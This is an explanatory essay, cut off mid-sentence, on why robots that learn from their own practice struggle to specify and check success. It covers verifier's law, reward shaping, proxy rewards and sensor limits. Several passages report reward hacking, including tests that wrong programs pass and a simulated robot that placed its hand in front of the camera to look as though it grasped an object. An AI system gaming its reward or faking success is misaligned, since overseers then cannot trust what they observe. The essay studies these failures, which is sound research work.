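# Specifying and checking success as a limit on robots that learn from their own practice

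## What does a learner need to teach itself, and why do games and proofs supply it?

In robot learning, engineers train a machine to act instead of programming each movement by hand. The program they train, called a policy, is usually a neural network that turns what the robot senses into movements. Training often starts with imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements in similar situations. But demonstrations take hours of human work, and copying gives a policy no direct way to outdo the people it copied. Engineers would therefore like robots to practise alone, as programs that play board games and prove theorems already do. In this kind of training, called bootstrapped learning, the system produces its own attempts, and sometimes its own tasks, and improves from the results with little human help.

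Bootstrapped learning has gone much further in games and mathematics than in physical chores. One possible reason is that practice helps only a learner that can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Someone must first supply a specification, which is a statement of what counts as success that is precise enough for a machine to apply. The next step is verification, which means checking whether a particular attempt met the specification. Both steps take almost no effort in Go and formal proof.

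### The loop

Bootstrapped learning repeats five steps. First, the system chooses a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. It then makes an attempt, which runs from the starting position until success, failure or time-out. Roboticists call this attempt an episode and its recording a rollout. Next, a human or automatic judge gives the episode a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then updates the policy to make movements that led to high rewards more likely. Finally, a person or a machine does the reset, returning the cup to where it started.

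Reinforcement learning is training that increases reward by trial and error. Rewards can be sparse, given only at the end of an episode, or dense, given throughout. A sparse reward is easier to define, but the algorithm learns less from each attempt because it has to work out which of several hundred movements made the difference. Imitation needs no reward because it treats the demonstrator's movement as the correct one.

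Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers start with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, and train it further to output movements from camera images and an instruction. An instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" specifies the task but includes no test of whether the cup got there.

Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who listed three requirements for an environment in which an AI can practise: it must be possible to reset it, to make a great many attempts efficiently, and to reward them automatically. A kitchen does badly on all three, so the lack of an automatic way to judge success cannot be the whole explanation for slow progress in robotics, though it may be a large part.

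### Where Go, proofs and code get their judge

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the classic example of the loop running freely. Its developers gave it the rules of Go, chess and shogi but no human games to study. The program played against itself on a board in computer memory, which it could simply clear for the next game. It picked each move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The rules determined the result of each game. Training then pushed the network's forecast for each position toward that result, and its preferred moves toward the ones the search had selected. A better network improved the search, so the program faced a stronger opponent in the next game.

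The reward was sparse, with only one result for a whole game, but this was enough because the result was never wrong and the program could play millions of games. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit AlphaZero with fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. No human judge could have rewarded those strategies in advance, because nobody knew they were good.

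Mathematics has a similarly strict check when a proof is formal, meaning that it is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean is one such language. Its kernel, a small part of its code, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. DeepMind's AlphaProof got its reward from a formal proving system of this kind. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans and, Silver and Sutton report, generated a hundred million more. A robot arm making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need about 190 years to make a hundred million attempts.

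The most striking verdict from such a checker came in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he offered no conventional write-up, which would have been far too long for any human to check. The same day, Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that one independently written checker had accepted the entire proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds. This was a finished result, not a training run, but it shows that an automatic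 checker can judge proofs far too long for humans to check, and that its kernel can do so without representing the argument's overall plan.

For code, the check is usually a set of tests. A programmer prepares inputs and the outputs a correct program should give, and a machine runs each candidate program against them. Preparing the tests takes work, but the same set can then be used to check any number of attempts.

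### What makes a task easy to check

That trade of early effort for easier checking later is part of a more general account by the AI researcher Jason Wei in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei starts by observing that solving a problem and checking the solution often take very different amounts of effort. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

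Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Five properties make up verifiability:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many checks can run at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- Graded reward: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

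The fifth is the least demanding, because averaging many yes-or-no verdicts also yields a graded score. The reasoning behind the law is that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step provides a lot of information.

As evidence, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these were easy to verify. But Wei also says that a benchmark lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which the law could have failed, which weakens this evidence. The law is better treated as a plausible rule of thumb than as a measured relation.

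Wei does not work through robot tasks, but the criteria carry over easily enough. A rough application, with two physical tasks beside the digital ones, looks like this:

| Task | Objective truth | Speed | Scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Go | Yes, by the rules | Instant | Very large | No errors | Win or loss |
| Lean proof | Yes, once someone has fixed the statement | Often seconds; 28 minutes in one checker for the Riemann proof | Very large | Errors very rare | Accept or reject |
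| Code with tests | Mostly | Usually seconds | Very large | Depends on what the tests cover | Share of tests passed |
| Grasping an object | Mostly: the robot holds it or does not | Seconds | One attempt per robot at a time | Fair; the gripper may hold the wrong thing | Mostly held or not held |
| Folding a shirt | People differ on what is neat enough | Seconds for a person; no standard automatic test | One attempt per robot at a time | Poor; creases and layers hide from the camera | People can rank folds, by eye |

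Success at grasping is closer to code with tests than to shirt folding in how easily it can be checked, so digital and physical tasks differ in this respect only in degree. Both physical tasks do worst in the scale column, which has little to do with judging success. A robot is slow because its arm takes time to move. Wei attributes the faster progress of the digital world to speed of iteration, which depends on the time taken by both attempts and checks. A perfect success detector, meaning a program or model that determines whether an episode succeeded, would fix only the slow checks.

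### The argument for learning from experience

Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the fullest case for systems that learn from their own practice. They argue that AI has used up, or soon will, most of the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that imitation cannot lead far beyond what people already know. Human ratings also limit a learner, because when an expert scores a plan before anyone has carried it out, the learner can never discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of an action. A person can still supply the reward, for example by judging a cake recipe after eating the cake, not just reading the recipe.

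They also concede that the reinforcement learning systems that mastered board games, video games and the handling of a Rubik's cube did not make the leap to open-ended problems in the real world, which is the difficulty that matters for robots. Those systems learned in simulators with a clear reward, whereas real-world problems have many possible rewards and each seems ill-defined. They answer that the world has many measurable quantities, such as cost, error rates, speed and energy use, and that a neural network could select and combine them to suit a user's goal, using the user's satisfaction as a correction.

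For a goal like fitness this is fairly convincing, since heart rate and sleep are close to what the user wants. Folding a shirt has no comparable measure. A robot can measure its own speed and power consumption without learning whether the sleeves are tucked in. A network could turn sensor readings into a score, but it would be a reward model, a learned substitute for a hand-written reward, and it could be wrong. Silver and Sutton make a good case that a robot with a grounded reward could surpass its teachers, but it is unclear where the reward for housework would come from.

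### Where the checks in code and mathematics fail

Checks on digital tasks are also imperfect. Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass. This is a false positive, a failed attempt that the check counts as a success. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, cite test suites that accept programs able to pass only the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. A policy can learn to exploit such gaps, earning a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. This is called reward hacking, and robots are as vulnerable to it as language models.

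Researchers disagree about whether training makes these errors worse. On one view the trained model merely inherits them, and there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose training maximises reward while penalising any drift from the starting model. The best policy then gives answer *y* to question *x* with a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability for that answer, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. A correct answer and a wrongly accepted one earn the same *r*, so training multiplies both by the same factor and the odds between them stay put. One experiment on this side found that wrong verdicts in up to 20% of cases cost less than a point of performance. On the opposing view, training amplifies the errors, and other experiments have found just that, sometimes from a trace of contaminated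 data.

Li and colleagues looked for what decides between the two outcomes. They trained a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a check that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each question. They varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer, which left the check's error rate unchanged. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers the check accepted. When every question had a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97%. When all 64 questions had the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16% on average and accuracy at 84%.

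That 16% is shaky, since the ten runs behind it ranged from 2% to 56%, but at a higher learning rate all ten runs ended well above their starting point. The network's shared weights explain this result. When the check accepts a wrong answer on one question, the network becomes more likely to give that answer on every question, and a rejection has the opposite effect. Two repairs to the check that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Multiplication tables are very different from real software, and Li and colleagues offer the mechanism only as a hypothesis about why larger studies disagree. Still, it is a reason to examine whether any check keeps making the same mistake, as well as how often it errs.

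Proof checkers have different weaknesses. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a false proof through, but several independently written kernels now exist, and one bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The larger problem is that a formal statement may not match what its author meant. According to the Lean reference manual, a successful check is meaningful only if one believes that the two correspond.

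Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It asserts that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* all to 0 refutes the statement, but it still compiles. The slip is harmless in one respect, because no proof of the statement can pass, so a program that trained on it would never earn a reward.

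An error in the other direction, where the formal statement is true but weaker than intended, is easier to miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for around 38 does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper.

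The trouble comes from translating prose, and Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* that no algorithm can do this faithfully in every case. They also show that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not match the proof in the accompanying text. The mismatch undermines the text as an argument, but the theorem still stands if the formal statement is the right one. Humans still have to confirm that it is, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done most of this checking beforehand by vetting the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers isolated that statement in a separate file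 and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that.

### Two separate problems

The Navier–Stokes result also illustrates a specification problem. The prize question is whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company's system proved statements C and D of the official formulation, which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts usually leave that force out because they assume it makes no difference. The AI had therefore solved the problem as written, but not as many specialists pictured it. A better checker would not have prevented this, because the official wording allowed the force.

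A verification problem can arise even when the goal is stated precisely. Suppose an engineer tells a robot to tighten a bolt to 20 newton-metres. A torque sensor would show whether the robot had succeeded, but a camera alone would not, however the goal was worded, because the bolt looks the same at 10 newton-metres as at 20.

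## Why is it hard to write down what counts as success in a physical task?

A torque of twenty newton-metres is easy to specify because one number captures the whole goal, but most housework has no such number. "Fold the T-shirt" is clear enough for a person, who can usually recognise a bad fold. But a robot that practises alone needs a definition that a machine can apply to every attempt, including those nobody foresaw.

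### Three definitions of a folded shirt

In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had to define success when it used a method called RECAP to train a VLA to get better at chores and factory work through practice. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of the laundry task. The right-hand column below adds an invented result that would satisfy each version's wording.

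| Version | What counts as success | A result that fits the wording |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds | A lopsided fold with a sleeve sticking out |
| Eleven kinds of laundry | The item correctly folded and on a stack within 500 seconds | A tidy shirt with a button torn off |
| Strict T-shirt test | The shirt folded correctly, collar facing up, within 200 seconds | A neat fold beside a glass that the robot knocked over |

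All three leave out damage to the shirt, other objects on the table and whether the fold holds when someone picks the shirt up. The strict version addresses one aspect of neatness, which way the collar faces, because an earlier policy often laid it face down. After two rounds of practice with 600 attempts each, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. But the company had also narrowed the task to a single orange T-shirt that started flat on the table.

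The wording was also only part of the test. Human raters judged each episode on several measures of quality, and the company combined their judgements into one verdict of success or failure. This is a sensible way to evaluate a robot, but part of the specification existed only in the raters' judgement, so no machine could apply it.

### Where the wording falls short

"Folded" is a vague description of a shirt. It covers a crisp rectangle, a loose bundle and perhaps a roll, and adding "correctly" does not narrow it down. An engineer can replace the word with a measurement, such as requiring the edges to line up to within a centimetre, but then a shirt whose edges are off by 1.1 centimetres gets the same failing result as one that was never folded. Similarly, a 200-second time limit fails a robot that finishes in 201 seconds. Somebody has to choose these limits, and the right choice depends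 on what the shirt is for, since a shop display needs a neater fold than a gym bag.

Side conditions are harder because people rarely state them. The robot should not stretch the collar, smear grease on the cotton or sweep a phone off the table, and this list has no obvious end. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds of outcome that a good reward should cover, including collisions, fuel use, passenger comfort and effects on people outside the car. A reward that omits one of them treats every result of that kind as equally good. Someone must also decide how to weigh these outcomes against each other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier paper on the difficulty of "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork".

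Some requirements concern how the robot does the task. It might drag the shirt across a dirty floor, or swing its arm close to someone's face, and still leave the shirt perfectly folded in the corner. Both would count as successes under a definition that describes only the final scene.

People also disagree about what counts as success. For driving, Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators among the stakeholders, and their interests carry different weight in different regions. The researchers found no work on how to measure whether a reward fits those interests. With laundry, the stakes are lower and the owner can decide, but a company that sells the same robot to thousands of homes needs either many specifications or one that takes the owner's preferences as an input.

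### Paying for partial progress

A definition of success can be correct and still useless for training. If a robot starts with random movements and gets a reward only for a fully folded shirt, it will probably never get one. Engineers therefore often write a dense reward by hand, which rewards the robot for steps along the way, such as gripping a sleeve. Each of these steps needs its own definition of success, which can also be wrong.

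In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to place one Lego brick on another. The arm received a reward of 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for a finished stack. The program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table. The most detailed version of the reward also rose smoothly as the hand neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second. The arm never learned the task with the final reward alone. It learned to grasp, but not to stack, when rewards for reaching and grasping were added. It learned to stack only with the most detailed version.

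Several earlier reward designs failed. In one, the arm flipped the brick over, because the program computed the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. In another, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A third design produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. The simulator supplied the exact position of every brick, so poor vision did not cause these failures. Popov and colleagues point out that a real robot would need extra equipment to locate the bricks. Locating a T-shirt is harder still, because a crumpled cloth has no single position that a program could compare with a target.

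Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid most of these rewards. When they started episodes at various points along the path of an already trained controller, the final reward alone was enough, and the arm learned to stack in under an hour of practice on 16 simulated robots. Imitation gives today's robots a similar head start. After learning from demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's model succeeded often enough to improve from a judgment of success or failure at the end of each episode, plus a small penalty for every step taken. Dense rewards are therefore less necessary than they were in 2017, at least for tasks that people can demonstrate.

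### Shaping that leaves the goal alone

A typical failure of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide learning, is that the program collects the added rewards without completing the task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal gains 100, and each move towards it gains a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so every round trip gains 1. With no time limit, going back and forth indefinitely scores more than reaching the goal.

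Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus without this defect. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which should be higher for more promising states. The bonus for a move is the change in potential:

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* and *s*′ are the states before and after the move, and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. If the potential rises by 3 with each position, a step back now loses the 3 gained by a step forward. The total reward for a round trip is therefore −2, the same as without the bonus.

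The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. When we add up the discounted bonuses for *T* moves, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and the policy cannot affect its starting state. Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are therefore optimal with and without the bonus. They also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of bonus guarantees this without further assumptions about the task.

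For the T-shirt, Φ might count the folds completed so far, so the robot could no longer gain reward by folding and unfolding the same sleeve. In the Lego task, a potential would have removed the incentive to keep holding the brick. Measuring height from the wrong point would still have wasted practice, but it would not have made flipping the brick the best policy.

The original reward still has to be specified correctly. If *r* rewards a torn shirt in the right corner, so does *r*′. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the bonus has the same effect on learning as starting the algorithm with the potential as its first estimate of how good each state is. The bonus can guide the robot's search, but it adds nothing to the definition of the task. A good potential is also hard to find. The ideal one is the most reward that a policy can still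 collect from each state, as Klassen notes, and knowing that would leave little to learn. Even a rough potential for folding a shirt requires a program that can count folds in a camera image.

### How well people write rewards

Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions for self-driving cars on two imagined cases, a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the first outcome, but of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both totals, seven gave the crash the higher score.

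They then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward gave a higher score for leaving it parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving still scored higher at about 2,000 times the crash rate they estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine came from a racing game, where a crash matters less, and all were research prototypes. But most of the papers had appeared at leading conferences or in leading journals, and avoiding crashes is an obvious requirement for driving.

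Suppose one laundry-folding robot leaves a shirt in the basket, while another tears it and then folds it neatly in 150 seconds. Under Physical Intelligence's wording, the second robot succeeds and the first fails, although most owners would rather have the intact shirt.

A reader cannot tell from a published reward whether its designers misunderstood the goal or expressed it wrongly. To separate the two, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, fixed the goal in advance and asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for it. The task involved a simulated creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The creature could eat only when it was not thirsty, and the goal was for it to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four numbers, one for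 each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

In at least one layout of the grid, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards worked, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. A common mistake was to rate how good each situation seemed and forget that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, a reasonable-sounding score for a halfway stage. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and drink for ever.

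Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards for partial progress, although the available algorithms could learn from a reward for reaching the goal alone. Trial and error also misled many of them. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose rewards worked in the easy layouts, 15 submitted one that did much worse with some standard algorithm than another they had already tried. A reward tuned on one robot's training set-up may therefore fail when engineers change the set-up.

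The participants had advantages that an engineer working on a laundry robot lacks. Their goal was exact, the program always knew the true state, and a new trial took minutes. However, they spent only an hour on a toy problem, and an engineer with a month would presumably notice a creature that never eats.

### When is a stand-in safe?

Any reward that a person can write for a chore is a proxy, a stand-in for what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when training on a proxy could do harm. Let *J*₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect and *J*₂(π) its total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

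*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, a switch from π′ to π looks like an improvement on the proxy and is really a step backwards.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1. A proxy reward that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in the rooms' values. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that assigns 1 to each room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, though the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

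Roughly, a designer can leave details out of the proxy if all of them together matter less than any single thing it rewards. A shirt-folding reward that ignores the shirt's condition and the other objects on the table fails this test, because a ruined shirt and a broken glass matter more than one good fold.

Skalse and colleagues also proved a much more general result. If a policy may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is a sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward for taking it there. Outside these two exceptions, some shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

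The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, because it shows that a harmful "improvement" exists somewhere among all possible policies. Training may never come near it, though. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and they show that safe, non-trivial pairs of rewards always exist for a finite list of policies.

A later definition of reward hacking is closer to what an engineer would measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) starts with a base policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses this less strict definition. For a robot that first learned by imitation, the natural base is the imitation policy, so the test is whether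 the robot folds worse than it did when practice began.

### Goals that no ordinary reward can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed with the kind of reward that most reinforcement learning uses. This kind, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole attempts, and proved that each type includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

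Suppose a robot stacks two shirts and the owner wants both collars to point the same way, either left or right. If the reward depends only on the shirt in the gripper, two lefts and two rights must both earn the highest total. Left must then be as good as right for each shirt, so a mixed stack also earns the highest total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples with the same structure, in which there are two states, two actions, and a requirement that links the choice in one state to the choice in the other.

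Their other counterexample involves a state that the policy never reaches. A family may want the robot to stop whenever a child's hand comes near. If no hand appears during practice, a policy that would stop earns the same total reward as one that wouldn't, whatever the reward function.

Engineers can often solve the collar problem by adding information to the state. A camera that sees the whole stack is enough to check the collars, and a clock is enough to check the 200-second limit, since a picture of a finished fold doesn't show how long it took. But a reward that depends on the whole history is hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Another option is to use a reward made of several numbers, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves can pick out any set of policies that do not act at random. For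 folding laundry, this kind of problem is probably less of an obstacle than the vague words and missing side conditions. It matters more for long chores, in which what the robot should do next depends on what it did half an hour ago.

### Other ways to state the goal

Since numbers are an awkward way to describe a folded shirt, researchers have tried other forms. One is logic. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the scene, such as "the collar faces up". Temporal logic combines predicates with words like "always", "eventually" and "until", so an engineer could write:

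eventually (folded and in the corner and collar up), and always (glass upright).

Formulas like this handle requirements on order and method well, and can naturally include side conditions. But they do not add conditions that nobody thought of or make a word like "folded" less vague. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that such goals work best in simulators and specially equipped laboratories, where a program can look up the state of each object. A program usually cannot do this in an ordinary home, even when a language model writes the conditions.

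A photograph of a well-folded shirt avoids the vague word by showing the shape the owner wants. But someone still has to set a threshold for how closely the result must match. The photograph also doesn't specify which of its features matter. The shirt may be white and lie in the corner with its collar to the left, and perhaps only the collar's position is required. Zhang and colleagues add that comparisons with a goal image can be sensitive to changes in the viewpoint, the robot's body, the look of the objects and the layout of the scene. A video of a full demonstration also shows how to do the task, but it mixes the demonstrator's habits with the real requirements.

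Several examples of success can show a robot which details of the result may vary. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes robots that learned from about 80 images of finished tasks. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, learned to tell success from failure, and its estimated probability of success served as the reward. During practice, the robot also showed a person 25 to 75 of its own images to be labeled as successes or failures. One robot learned to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, a goal that no single image could express. Another learned in under four hours to drape a cloth smoothly over a box. A hand-written reward based on the gripper's distance from its target failed at the cloth task because the gripper moved to the target in a straight line.

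Examples therefore help with both vague words and thresholds, since the user labels doubtful cases instead of choosing a number. Images of final scenes still don't show how the robot got there or whether the underside of the cloth is damaged. Using examples also introduces a new weakness, because the classifier may misjudge scenes unlike them. In one of Singh's tests, a robot had to push an object onto a marker. It found an odd arm position that the classifier scored as certain success, even though the object was still off the marker. Singh's team responded by adding the robot's own attempts to the classifier's training data as examples of failure.

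Zhang and colleagues report that most models that score a robot's progress now take the goal as a sentence in plain language. This is by far the easiest form for the user, and it can include side conditions and instructions on method, such as "fold it in thirds, collar up, and don't touch the glass". But it leaves out physical detail, and more of it as tasks get longer. A model trained on a great deal of text may well infer that nobody wants a torn shirt. It will also apply some standard of neatness, which the user never chose and cannot easily inspect.

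An owner could combine these forms, using a sentence for the side conditions and a few photographs for the fold. People would still disagree, because a formula, a photograph or a sentence records the wishes of whoever supplied it. Two people who share a flat, for instance, may disagree about whether the same example shows success.

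## Why is it hard to check the outcome even when the goal is clear?

Even if two flatmates agree exactly how they want a shirt folded, someone or something still has to check after each attempt whether the robot succeeded. The robot's engineers also need to know whether practice is improving the policy, and a single episode gives them almost no evidence of that.

### What a camera leaves out

A camera records only the surfaces facing it when it takes a picture, and success in a chore often depends on something the picture doesn't show clearly. A plug resting against a socket and one fully inside it may differ by only a few millimetres in the image. A jar lid can look closed when its thread is crossed. A picture of an opaque mug from the side doesn't show how much tea is inside, and a tomato may look fine just after a gripper has squeezed it too hard.

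Robot hands make checking even harder because the hand covers the object it is working on. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, describes a robot that rotated objects without vision. It used 16 touch sensors, each of which registers only contact or no contact.

A camera can also miss what happens between pictures. At ten pictures a second, each gap lasts a tenth of a second, long enough for an elbow to tap a glass. A check that uses only the last picture misses far more, such as the robot dropping a cup and picking it up again.

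No check can get around this with the pictures alone. Write *o* for everything the sensors recorded in an episode, and *q*(*o*) for the share of episodes with that recording that really succeeded. The best possible check gives whichever verdict is more likely, so it is wrong in a share

min(*q*(*o*), 1 − *q*(*o*))

of those episodes. If 30 of every 100 bolts that look tight are loose, a check that has only the picture will misjudge at least 30 of them. A larger neural network cannot lower that number. Only more information can, such as a reading from a torque sensor.

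### The hand in front of the camera

The share *q*(*o*) also depends on the policy, and practice can make it worse. The best-known example comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a programmed reward. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the clip in each pair that was closer to the goal. A reward model learned to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to score well on it. During practice, the person judged more pairs, selected from those the reward model was least certain about. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

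OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was trained on human judgments of video clips to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The person judging knew the goal but could not tell from that viewpoint how far apart the hand and the object were. The robot did not need to intend to deceive anyone. Clips that looked like a grasp earned more reward, and appearing to grasp the object was presumably easier to learn than grasping it.

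OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. On a real robot, a second camera could provide the missing information. So could a sensor in the gripper, because the fingers usually close all the way when there is nothing between them.

### Outcomes that show later

Even for a grasp, somebody has to decide how long the robot must hold the object. One paper in Abuelsamen's survey requires the robot to hold it 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. A slowly slipping object can pass the shorter test and fail the longer one. One benchmark likewise counts a success only if the final condition lasts for a set time, which excludes momentary contact.

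Other results take hours or days to appear. A glued joint may come apart overnight, and a badly stacked pile of plates may stand until someone opens the cupboard. One laboratory has reached 850 attempts a day with a simple drawer task. If a robot glued joints at that pace and each result took a day to appear, it would finish 850 attempts before it learned anything from the first, and someone would have to label and store the joints in the meantime. Engineers will usually prefer to reward an earlier sign, such as how evenly the glue covers the surface, but then they again have to choose a good proxy.

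### A new sensor for each task

Special instruments can capture much of what an ordinary camera misses. Singh mentions thermal cameras for tracking liquids. A liquid warmer than its container shows up in a thermal image even when it is barely visible in an ordinary one. A scale under the cup measures how much the robot has poured.

Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, used a contact sensor to check that an arm did not touch the table while pushing a bowl. The sensor gave values around 20 without contact and above 500 with it, so they wrote the rule

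always (if contact > 100, then height > 0.25).

The height is that of the arm's tip, calculated from its joint angles. The rule works for its purpose, but an arm that never touches anything also satisfies it, and one of the six policies often failed to reach the bowl. An engineer would need another measurement to verify the push itself.

Each of these instruments answers a narrow question, so a new task often needs different equipment. A thermal camera is little use for checking a drawer's position, and a scale will not detect a crossed thread. Singh calls this need to equip every new task a significant bottleneck, and notes that it rules out learning in places without the equipment. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots learning in the real world still typically got their rewards from people who labelled episodes by hand, or from brittle hand-written functions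 that took extensive trial and error. A coding agent can write the software for a check, but somebody still has to install the instrument.

A robot can also test its own work by touching it. It can tug the plug, lift the mug or try to turn the bolt further. These tests add time to every attempt, and some undo the result. For example, the robot has to unfold a folded shirt to look for a crease inside it.

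### How many attempts show an improvement?

Now suppose that the check on each attempt is perfect. A policy succeeds in 15 of 20 attempts, and its engineers want to know its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of attempts. A common answer is the Wilson interval. With *n* attempts and an observed share of successes *p*, its limits are

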